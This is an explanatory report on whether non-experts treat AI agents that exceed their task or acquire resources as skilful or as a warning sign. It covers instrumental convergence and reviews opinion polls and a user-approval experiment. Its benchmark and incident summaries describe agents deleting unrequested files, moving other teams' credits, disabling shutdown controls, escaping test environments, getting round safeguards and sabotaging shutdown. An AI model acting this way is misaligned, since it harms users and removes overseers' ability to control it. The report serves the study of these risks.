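# How non-experts judge AI plans that expand in scope and acquire resources

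## What is an expansive AI plan, and why do safety researchers see a warning in it?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as email, a web browser, payments or program code, to reach a goal someone has given it. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket to Leeds rather than just list the trains, as a chatbot would. Companies now sell agents for writing software, office work and household errands, and many users let them run without watching each step.

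AI agents sometimes do more than they were asked to do. Some delete files that nobody mentioned, or acquire a password, an account or a new permission while finishing a job. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, tend to see such behaviour as a warning. A common hypothesis is that people outside the field see the same behaviour as skill. Most of the evidence on this comes from incidents and from polls and experiments designed for other purposes. Judging the hypothesis requires a clear definition of the behaviour and an assessment of how strong the case for alarm is, because laypeople are only missing a warning if the behaviour is one.

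### One request, three plans

In an invented example, a parent on a school committee connects an AI agent to her email and the committee's shared folder, and asks it to organise the spring fundraising sale. She wants the sale held in the gym on a Saturday in May, with a budget of £200, volunteers from the parents' list and a flyer she can print.

The agent could answer with a modest plan. It writes to the parents on the list, draws up a rota for the tables, drafts the flyer and sends her a shopping list that comes to £180.

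The AI could answer with a wider plan. Besides producing the rota and the flyer, it would write to forty local businesses for raffle prizes, pitch the story to a newspaper, move the sale to a larger hall and start a fundraising calendar for next year.

Or it could answer with an acquisitive plan. It opens a payment account in the committee's name and sets up an online shop. It finds the school office's mailing password in an old email and uses it to reach every family. Then it asks the parent for administrator rights and for permission to keep running after the sale to manage the proceeds.

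The *scope* is the set of actions her request authorises, whether stated or reasonably implied. *Overreach* is any action or planned action outside that scope, even if it helps her. *Resource acquisition* is when the agent obtains money, accounts, credentials, computing power, permissions or copies of itself that nobody gave it. A plan is expansive if it contains overreach, resource acquisition or both.

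A task's scope has no sharp boundary. Plenty of parents would say that asking the bakery for a raffle prize is part of organising a sale, but fewer would say the same of the new hall. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, contrast conventional software, which draws a hard line between permitted and forbidden actions, with agents, which have to infer that line from an ordinary sentence. Technical access doesn't define the scope either. The parent gave the agent her whole mailbox because she couldn't share only the part about the sale. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of several agents sharing one system, argues that an agent should keep to its assignment even where nothing technically stops it, and that real systems cannot tailor permissions to each task. By that standard, the office password was outside the agent's scope even though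 the agent could access it.

### Instrumental convergence, and where it gives way

Safety researchers single out the acquisitive plan because of *instrumental convergence*, a thesis older than today's AI agents. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) follows Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom in listing the usual candidates: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing better technology, and getting more resources. The payment account, the password and the request to stay on after the sale all fit this list.

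The argument relies on several claims that people often merge but that deserve different levels of confidence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates them.

Hardly anyone disputes the opening claim, that certain means raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. Carlsmith illustrates it with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI players at hide and seek, in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The players were rewarded only for hiding and finding, but they learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps because controlling them decided the game. Thorstad sets out a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) that expresses the intuition mathematically. It defines the power of a situation, roughly, as the best future reward an agent could get from it, averaged over the rewards the agent might have. If situation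 A allows every kind of future that situation B allows, and others too, then at least as many ways of shuffling rewards across outcomes make A more powerful as make B more powerful. Shutdown leaves an agent exactly one future, so staying on tends to be the more powerful situation across these shuffles.

A human volunteer would also need a cash box, and might well open an account. If resources help with nearly any goal, then seeking them reveals very little about which goal an agent has. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) therefore defines the minimum resources and permissions needed for each of a series of computer maintenance jobs, and counts only the excess. By that test, the school sale's payment account may be acceptable if the committee had no other way to take card payments, but the administrator rights are excessive. Seven models worked through 2,800 tasks. An automated judge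 flagged 51, human reviewers upheld 40, and the corrected rates ran from zero to about 5.6% per model. Some of those cases look more like confusion than power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, would finish a job and then start the next one in the queue without instructions.

Different goals can also call for different means. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo-3, calls this "instrumental divergence" and gives it as one reason to treat the instrumental convergence thesis as conditional. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but adds that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He expects the thesis to predict best for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which a fundraising assistant does not have.

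A stronger claim is that capable agents will pursue these means. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his own aims, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He also thinks the theorem gives the claim little support, since it counts the ways an agent's rewards could be rearranged and provides little information about the rewards any actual agent has. Carlsmith had anticipated a version of the first objection. He argues that human restraint depends on circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He concedes that training might produce systems that do not consider power-seeking plans, but thinks this would be a "delicate dance" in a system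 that can tell how well such plans would work.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this claim by giving ten models seven office-like computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Blocking the official route raised the count from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Models took the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when the rules allowed it but it no longer helped. Telling them that the stakes were critical made no difference. In one pair of runs, two models were each 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team and noted that finance would reconcile the transfer later, while GPT-5.5 reported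 the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The shortcut's usefulness does seem to drive some of the behaviour, as the thesis predicts, but the rates were low and there was no direct sign of coherent planning against users.

Seeking some power is still far from seeking enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that most people pursue wages, far fewer seriously harm others in pursuit of great power, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show that AI agents would go far enough to disempower humanity. Carlsmith also treats this as a claim that needs its own argument. In his six-step case, convergence applies to capable, planning systems whose objectives have already gone wrong, and he assigns a separate probability to their power-seeking growing into permanent human disempowerment. Combining the steps, he put the risk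 of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

Much of the behavioural evidence for these larger claims is weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation on whether they measured what they set out to measure and whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. None did well on the second criterion. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability and covers systems only up to mid-2025. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers collected striking anecdotes, ran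 few controls and read human intentions into their animals. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recount one example of the problem, in which models sabotaged their own shutdown at high rates in a simple mathematics test and a follow-up analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

This matters for judging the public's reactions, because a parent who sees the payment account and is not worried has not necessarily missed anything. The account is weak evidence about the agent's goals, and specialists disagree about how weak. The borrowed password is stronger evidence of a simpler problem, which is that the agent does not follow its instructions.

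### Overreach on harmless tasks

Several research teams have measured that plainer problem, which can be understood without a theory of power. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverEager-Gen, a benchmark for agents that write and run code. An action counts as overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something on the computer or reads from a sensitive place such as a folder of access keys. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth has an old-looking name but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted that last file. A user who checked only that the rubbish was gone would have thought the job was done well.

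The main test used 500 scenarios and fifteen pairings of four agent products with six underlying language models, for a total of about 7,500 runs. Three of the models ran inside all four products, which allows a direct comparison.

| Agent product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
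| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands (open platform) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

*Share of runs with at least one overeager action, from Qu and colleagues.*

The product affected the rate of overreach more than the model did. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in more than a quarter of its runs inside Claude Code, but in only about one in ninety inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The figures therefore reflect permission settings as much as any tendency in the model. They are probably also a little high, because runs were scored by fixed rules, and people who rechecked a sample of 50 runs agreed with only 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged.

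A smaller experiment varied only the wording of the request. In 76 paired scenarios, the prompt either stated what the user had authorised or left this out. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overreached in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. With the other two models, the rate rose from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%. Agents may well overreach less when the prompt states what they are allowed to do, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers had picked these scenarios by hand, and one of the rates was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another. In the full benchmark, where four other features varied along with the wording, the gap for Claude Code and GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Few users write such statements, and the parent in the example did not.

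Tests of newer models on everyday tasks found similar results. Zhang and colleagues turned 44 real cases into 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, healthcare and office work, and found overreach in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In their opening example, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and the agent deletes several itself. The emails were promotions, so the only harm was that the agent made the decision for her. Across matched tasks, agents overreached at similar rates whether the extra action did direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%), and more reasoning effort made no overall difference. Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% when they didn't, though consulting may not be the cause of the difference.

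AI agents often don't need to overreach to complete a task. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 test cases, each with an adequate, compliant route and a tempting unauthorised one. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run completed the task without unauthorised action.

### How METR scores incidents

Benchmarks don't show how far agents go in situations that weren't designed to elicit misbehaviour. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, publishes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. It scores each case separately for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Examples of overreach in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) include breaking out of a closed test environment,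 getting round a safeguard, and acquiring or using resources that were off limits.

Grading first places each case in one of four tiers, based on the level of oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from behaviour within the bounds of the task, through subverting routine security, to resisting an active human investigation or shutdown. An AI grader, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the case within its tier. For overreach, it bases this on how hard it would have been for a human to achieve the same thing.

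Of the 44 cases, 25 combine overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. None involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or wiping its logs. METR reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish the job or appear to have finished it. It says it knows of no agent outside artificial scenarios that took egregious action to gain long-term power, which fits the small numbers from the convergence experiments. The catalogue cannot show how common any of this is, because METR chose 18 cases from its own tests for being interesting, and another 21 come from safety documents that Anthropic published about its own models. Cases from companies that publish nothing are included only if those companies share them privately.

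### Two judgements of one plan

On METR's scale, overreach that takes more skill gets a higher, meaning worse, score than other overreach in the same tier. The hypothesis about the public is that skill makes overreach look better. Comparing the two views requires two separate ratings.

A *competence judgement* rates a plan or action as skilled, intelligent or useful. A *warning judgement* takes it as evidence that the system may be unsafe or needs limits. A high rating on one doesn't require a low rating on the other, so the parent could give the acquisitive plan nine out of ten for both skill and alarm.

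Agent benchmarks already score task completion and overreach separately. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, 1,209 of the 6,327 runs that completed the task also contained overreach, and the two rates were uncorrelated across 24 combinations of model, effort setting and agent software. Whether people also judge completion and overreach separately is a question for psychology that the benchmark does not answer, because it measures only what agents did.

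Some findings would suggest confusion without proving it. High marks for the acquisitive plan would show that readers admire it, but they could also be alarmed by it. A user who approves a step outside the task may have seen the risk and accepted it. A low warning rating might mean only that the reader never noticed the password.

To show that an agent's competence keeps non-experts from seeing a warning in its plan, researchers would need to randomly assign people with no professional background in AI or software to read one of the three plans for the sale. The plans would all raise the same amount of money, and researchers would check that readers had noticed the accounts and the password, then ask them to rate both competence and warning. They would also need to vary how skillfully the agent carries out the overreach while keeping the overreach itself the same. If warning ratings fell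 as the execution became more skillful, competence would be hiding the warning. If they held steady or rose, readers would be weighing the warning against the competence, and might choose the plan anyway. Giving safety researchers the same materials would show whether the effect is specific to non-experts. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison, so the hypothesis currently rests on studies that measure one of the two ratings, or only something close to it.

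## What do people tell pollsters about giving AI agents control?

Opinion polls are the most plentiful evidence on how the public sees AI agents, and most of them seem to count against the hypothesis that people admire agents that go beyond their instructions. If people did, we would expect them to want agents to have more freedom, and most say they don't. The strength of this evidence depends on what the pollsters asked, because someone can want tight limits on AI in general and still admire a particular thing it did.

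### Acting without approval

The company Censuswide polled 2,000 UK adults on how much control they would give an AI agent over their lives. Cawley (2026) reported the poll in October in *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*, and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), breaks down the answers. Of those polled, 34% would give an agent no control at all, 27% preferred an agent that prepares an action and waits for approval, and 23% would let it do routine tasks if it asked before more important steps.

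Those figures add up to the 84% in the headlines, the share who would give an agent moderate control at most. That share includes both people who want no agent at all and people who would let one work unsupervised for much of the day. Half the sample would accept an agent on terms like these. InternetUA names no sponsor, though it quotes a partner at the law firm Punter Southall on who is liable when an agent does something illegal.

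In December 2025, YouGov asked UK adults which tasks they would never trust AI with, whatever the circumstances, in an online poll for which it names no outside client. In that poll, 72% chose acting on their behalf without prior approval for each action, more than chose driving a vehicle without human oversight (62%). In the American version, 68% said they would never let AI act for them unless they reviewed each action. The words "each action" probably matter, because someone who is happy for an agent to sort email unasked, but not to pay bills, could reasonably choose that option.

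YouGov also asked, in samples of 1,187, how far people trust AI to go beyond giving information and make decisions or take actions. In the UK, 14% trusted it at least somewhat and 60% did not. (The summary at the top of the YouGov article gives 18%, which is the American figure.) In the US, 18% trusted it and 53% did not. Trust in AI to provide information was also low, at 28% in the UK and 31% in the US, while just over 40% in each country did not trust it to do so. A good part of the distrust of agents is therefore distrust of AI in general, and only the rest is a reaction to AI making decisions or taking actions.

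People's general attitudes toward AI are also a poor guide to what they will delegate to it. Young Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 think it does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, the largest rise of any age group. Yet in the American YouGov poll, 26% of Generation Z trusted AI to act, against 18% of all adults. Use and worry are also both common in the wider population. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in which 49% used chatbots and 40% expected AI to harm society.

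### Money, accounts and messages

Some people become more willing to give AI control when the question names a specific task. In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens which jobs they would let AI do without human review or oversight. The most widely accepted were negotiating the price of a major purchase and handling phone calls and messages, each accepted by 28%. In contrast, 65% said they would definitely not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on. Among people who use AI at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate the purchase, compared with 8% of those who never use it. The poll doesn't show whether using AI makes people more trusting or whether trusting people use AI more.

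There is some evidence that experience with AI doesn't teach people much about where its dangers lie, which makes daily users' willingness to give it control less reassuring. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, an online quota sample reweighted to match the population. In the survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but they averaged 49% correct when judging 12 statements about AI, compared with 48% for all respondents.

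The same researchers asked about decisions with serious consequences, such as hiring, loans and parole. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, though 34% would let it assist with hiring. Institutions make these decisions about respondents. A person might not want an employer's AI to reject her application but still be content for her own agent to send applications.

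Giving an AI access to a bank account is closer to the acquisitive plan for the school sale. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, commissioned an online survey of 5,026 people with day-to-day bank accounts in April 2026. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 13% were willing to give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and 70% were not. About 2% of the whole sample, or 14% of those who had used AI for a personal finance task, had already given it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

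### Surveys with something to sell

Much of the remaining polling on agents and money comes from companies in the business, and the results vary with the question. The payments firm Aevi surveyed more than 3,000 adults about AI-led payments. FF News reports that 54% worried they would be unable to stop or override AI decisions, and 49% worried that payments could happen without their clear consent. FF News' *Research From Checkout.com Reveals 40% of Brits Would Let AI Agents Handle* covers another payments firm's study of 4,000 UK and US consumers and leads with the 40% of Britons who would be comfortable letting agents do routine shopping. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* reports on a survey of 2,299 US adults. Its headline is the most enthusiastic of the three, but the article says consumers insist on controls and on being able to reverse transactions once money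 is involved.

These results are compatible, since the same person could be comfortable with an agent reordering washing powder and worried about being unable to stop it. The questions also influence the answers. People shown a list of worries will report worries, and some people asked about routine shopping will say they are comfortable with it. It isn't clear which result suits the sponsor, because a payments company can sell services for agents to people who trust agents and safeguards to people who don't.

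*Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (Hale, 2026) reported a claim by the consultancy Accenture that 74% trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend. This finding seems to fit the hypothesis best, but someone may think an agent is better than a friend at finding a cheap flight without wanting it to buy the ticket. Only one in ten consumers trust agents to complete transactions without their approval. A month earlier, a rival consultancy, EY (2026), concluded from its own research that UK users want greater control and transparency, and told companies to make human oversight visible. Both firms advise businesses on adopting AI. Their surveys are reasonable evidence that people hold the views they report, but weak evidence of how the public divides overall, because the sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which answer to put in the headline.

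Reader polls have a different weakness because respondents choose whether to take part. Horne (2026), in *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line*, reports a poll that asked readers of the technology site Android Authority whether they would give a language model full access to their computer. Of those who responded, 43% would refuse for security reasons and 27% weren't interested. One in four would agree if the access were properly secured, and fewer than 4% had no worries. Horne doesn't give the number of votes.

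The site ran the poll in its coverage of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works directly on a user's computer. The site described OpenClaw as impressively capable but warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The voters were therefore interested enough in agents to read about one, and many had probably just read about how it could go wrong. Their answers can't be used to estimate the views of the public, or even of the site's readers as a whole. The poll shows that some technically minded people can consider an agent capable and still refuse it access, as we would expect if people judged competence and warning signs separately.

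### Fear of losing control

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that led the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, published a survey that comes closer to safety researchers' concerns. The survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), polled 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "Expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled humans across many tasks, and later one of "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans. They then rated possible risks as good or bad reasons not to develop each.

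In the survey, 66% of respondents said the possibility of systems becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. For expert-level AI, 64% said the same about systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways, and 59% about systems improving themselves without human permission. Self-improvement without permission is close to the kind of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, and most respondents saw it as a danger when the survey listed it under risks.

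Respondents were just as ready to accept the benefits, with 83% calling curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI and 67% saying the same of solving major scientific problems with superhuman AI. People rated each item separately and could agree with all of them, so the 66% figure doesn't show how they would weigh loss of control against a cure. The length of the descriptions also matters, because respondents had just read that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations" and that critics warn of extreme risks, which few of them would have had in mind when using a chatbot.

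Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 77% saw uncontrollable AI as a good reason not to develop superhuman systems, compared with 52% of low scorers. This gap is weaker evidence that laypeople miss the warning than it seems, because the scoring builds in some of the link between knowledge and concern. Two of the answers counted as correct were that AI can already deceive humans and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who believe those things have more reason to be alarmed. Fewer than half of respondents knew about deception, and even fewer about shutdown, where the experimental evidence is disputed.

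By contrast, people who described themselves as experts were more likely to support unrestricted development. Support was 46% among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 39% among daily users, the same as among the low scorers. Heavy users and people in the industry are probably the wrong comparison group for studying how safety researchers differ from the public.

Large shares of people express concern when pollsters ask broad questions about fear of AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of 3,488 US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In YouGov's December polls, 75% of Britons and 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten humanity. But in the Censuswide poll ten months later, only 19% of Britons called AI a threat to humanity, according to InternetUA.

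British fear probably did not fall by three quarters in between. The title of a September YouGov article, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, points to the opposite trend. The difference is more likely due to wording. YouGov's 75% includes 45% who were "somewhat" concerned about something AI might "eventually" do, which takes much less conviction than calling AI a threat outright. Only 29% were very concerned.

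Reversing a question can also change the result. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies attitudes to AI, 71% of Americans supported government regulation that slows AI development. When pollsters asked about opposing such regulation instead, 37% opposed it. If wording made no difference, at most 29% would have done so. Some people agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. An effect of eight points or more can matter when a poll reports a narrow majority, but it is far too small to turn the 72% who would never let AI act without approval into a minority.

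### How losing control ranks among other worries

Asking people about many risks at once better shows what worries them. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study by the research group Clearer Thinking, which recruited 403 people in the US through its own participant platform in October 2025. Each participant read descriptions of 16 concerns in random order and rated them from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, and authoritarian control third. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh, also behind job losses, concentrated power and autonomous weapons.

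The seventh-place ranking is imprecise. The top three concerns ranked clearly above most of the list, but the next twelve were so close that a different sample could easily reorder them. On average, people were at least somewhat concerned about everything except AI suffering. The examples used to describe ceding control were also fairly mild. They were software that picks advertisements and algorithms that choose what people watch on YouTube or TikTok. The description did not include an agent that takes a password after someone asks it for help.

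Other rankings also put everyday harms first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 randomly selected US adults in June and July 2026. Over the next ten years, 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on personal privacy and data security, and 58% expected a negative impact on jobs. Heavy users were exactly as pessimistic about privacy and data security as everyone else. The survey didn't ask about AI escaping control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters worry most about the reliability of the models, followed by job displacement. In the FCA survey, where people rated 12 worries about AI in financial services, 68% were highly concerned about misuse of their data and 59% about losing control of their money.

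The common worries are mostly about what companies, criminals and governments will do with AI, or about AI being wrong. None of them clearly covers an agent that exceeds its instructions while doing good work. InternetUA reports that 14% of respondents in the Censuswide poll worried that using AI could make it harder to stay out of legal trouble. TechRadar's *'You could be responsible for what your AI does'* adds that many Britons would blame the agent's designer if it broke the law. Concern about legal trouble is probably the closest these polls come to a worry about overreach, and few people share it. But concern about privacy could also lead people to object to overreach. The parent might rightly object to an agent reading old emails for a password because it is snooping, without thinking about power-seeking at all.

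### The closest thing to a plan

Nearly all these questions concern AI in general or a task described in a few words. The exception is the FCA survey, which described specific services. Each person saw three versions of one of five financial tasks. In the first, the AI reviews the customer's accounts or policies and recommends what to do. In the second, it can also act, but only with permission each time. In the third, it acts alone in situations the customer has specified in advance, and reports afterwards.

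| Task | Recommends only | Acts with permission each time | Acts alone within set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| All tasks | 36% | 30% | 20% |

*Share who would definitely or probably use the service if it were available now, from the FCA.*

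Overall support fell six points when the AI could act, and another ten when it no longer needed permission. Most people rejected even the version that only makes recommendations, so their objection had little to do with how much autonomy the AI had.

The survey also asked what effect each version would have, and some of the answers come close to judgements of competence. For insurance, people who expected the recommending version to improve their decisions outnumbered those who expected it to worsen them by 38 points. For the version that acts alone, the margin was 5 points. More people expected the recommending version to reduce mistakes than to increase them, by 25 points, but for the version that acts alone, those expecting more mistakes led by 11 points. The other tasks, taken together, followed the same pattern. Respondents expected the more autonomous AI to be worse at the job as well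 as riskier, which is roughly the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. These results call for some caution because everyone saw the versions in the same order, from least to most autonomous, which may have led them to mark the last one down.

A minority looked more like the people the hypothesis describes. In the FCA survey, about a fifth of consumers use AI at least monthly and trust it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them. Of this group, 51% were likely to use the version that acts alone, compared with 21% of regular users who lacked that trust. The trusting group was also less worried about losing control of their money (42% against 57%), and more likely to believe, wrongly, that they would have a formal route to complain if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice (39% against 18%). Confidence in the AI and relaxed attitudes to control are correlated here,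 though the survey can't establish that one causes the other.

However, even the most autonomous version of the AI in the FCA survey doesn't overreach. The insurance AI renews or switches policies according to "the rules you have set". It doesn't cancel a policy the customer never mentioned, or open an account in her name to get a better price. Respondents were also judging a service they had never used, without seeing any results. If an agent's competence does make people miss a warning sign, this presumably happens when they can see that the work is good, after the agent has found the cheaper policy or filled the school gym.

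Judging by these polls, the public is neither complacent about AI nor eager to give it power. The polls don't test whether the same people would spot the problem in a plan that worked, or whether they would refuse when an agent asked to take one more step. A future poll could test the first question cheaply by adding a fourth version to the FCA's list, in which the AI gets the customer a better deal by doing something she had not authorised.

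## What do non-experts do when an agent asks to go beyond its task?

Most people tell pollsters that an AI agent should get their approval before it acts. This protects them only if they refuse the actions they don't want. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent that sometimes proposed actions nobody had asked for. They approved 40% to 67% of these proposals, depending on how the permission system worked.

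### A simulated day

Yan recruited adults in the US through the research platform UserTesting in August 2026. In a session of about 11 minutes, each person followed a scripted assistant through a day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were actions that served the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport or sending a colleague a meeting invitation. The other seven were overreach, including buying travel insurance and reading the user's private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action, with the data, recipient or amount involved, but no indication of which actions went beyond the task.

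Each person used one of three permission systems. One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action themselves. For another group of 44, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. Eight actions went ahead automatically, and people decided the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act when it came to spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

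The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which fits what people say they want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults about 45 scenarios from life and work, found that people prefer AI that does much of a task while they keep oversight, approval or the final decision. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both of the assistant's attempts to read it, without hindering the task. Only 10 participants chose "never" for private information and 23 chose "ask", though they could not know in advance what the assistant would try.

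### What people approved

| Action outside the task | Decided every action | Automated review | Own "ask" rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% (30 of 34) | 84% (37 of 44) | 100% (31 of 31) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% (12 of 34) | 50% (22 of 44) | 61% (19 of 31) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% (12 of 34) | 36% (16 of 44) | 59% (17 of 29) |
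| Read recent bank transactions | 35% (12 of 34) | 41% (18 of 44) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% (7 of 34) | 30% (13 of 44) | 48% (15 of 31) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% (11 of 34) | 39% (17 of 44) | 61% (19 of 31) |
| Read private messages | 35% (12 of 34) | 43% (19 of 44) | 74% (17 of 23) |
| **All seven** | **40.3%** | **46.1%** | **66.8%** |
| **Without the airport call** | **32%** (66 of 204) | **40%** (105 of 264) | **61%** (102 of 168) |

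*Approvals out of the requests people saw. Counts from Yan; the last row subtracts the airport call from the totals.*

People who decided every action treated the seven requests differently, approving the airport call 88% of the time and the public post 21% of the time. The call is the weakest case of overreach, because an assistant helping someone catch a plane might reasonably check the flight, and many people would think the request implied it. Without the call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%.

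Leaving out the call to the airport lowers the approval rate most for the group that decided everything, from two in five to about one in three, or roughly two of the six remaining actions per person. The same people approved 94% of the actions the task required, so they could mostly tell what belonged to the task. Yan's finding that 33 of the 35 people with their own rules approved overreach at least once is also less striking, because all 31 of them who received the request to call the airport approved it. But the differences between the groups don't shrink. Without the call, the gap between people who decided everything and people with their own rules grows slightly, from 26 to 28 percentage points.

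### Higher approval under people's own rules

The rate in the last column is high partly because the people who saw those requests were probably less cautious. Ten others had barred access to private information, so they never saw the requests about bank transactions or messages. A fairer comparison counts everything the assistant did, including what ran automatically under an "allow" rule. By that measure, the assistant carried out 60% of overreaching actions in the group with rules (148 of 245), compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. People had personally approved 133 of the 148.

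After statistical adjustment, the group with rules let through 20 points more overreach than the group that decided everything (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap with the automated-review group was not reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

Yan assigned only the early participants to groups at random. The group with rules came out small, so Yan recruited 19 more people for that group alone, bringing it to 35. Among the randomised participants, the gap between people with rules and people who decided everything was 25 points, so the later recruits did not create it, but that estimate rests on 16 people with rules. The permission systems also differed in more than one way, so Yan can conclude that people let more through under the whole arrangement, but not that writing rules made them do it.

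Another reason for caution about polls is that people who answer "never" in a survey sometimes approve a specific request when it appears on the screen. Before the day began, Yan asked everyone how an assistant should handle similar cases, such as one that decides to read private messages nobody asked it to touch. In the group with rules, 56 requests for overreach matched a case where the person had answered "never". They approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once. After the survey, these people had chosen "ask" as their rule, so they may already have been wavering.

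### Usefulness, stakes and control

Yan did not collect people's reasons for approving, so any explanation has to be inferred from the approval rates. Usefulness fits the most and least approved requests, since a call to confirm the flight could help a traveller and a public post about the trip does little for anyone. It fits the middle of the table less well, because deleting an old timesheet has nothing to do with the trip, yet people who decided everything approved it exactly as often as the travel insurance.

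That group gave the same approval to a permanent deletion and a look through private messages as to a $12 purchase. The first two are more serious, so low stakes may not fully explain why people said yes. Stakes are also hard to judge in a simulation, because the money and messages belonged to nobody and participants risked nothing by approving. People would probably refuse more often if the agent were using their own bank account, but nobody has measured how much more often.

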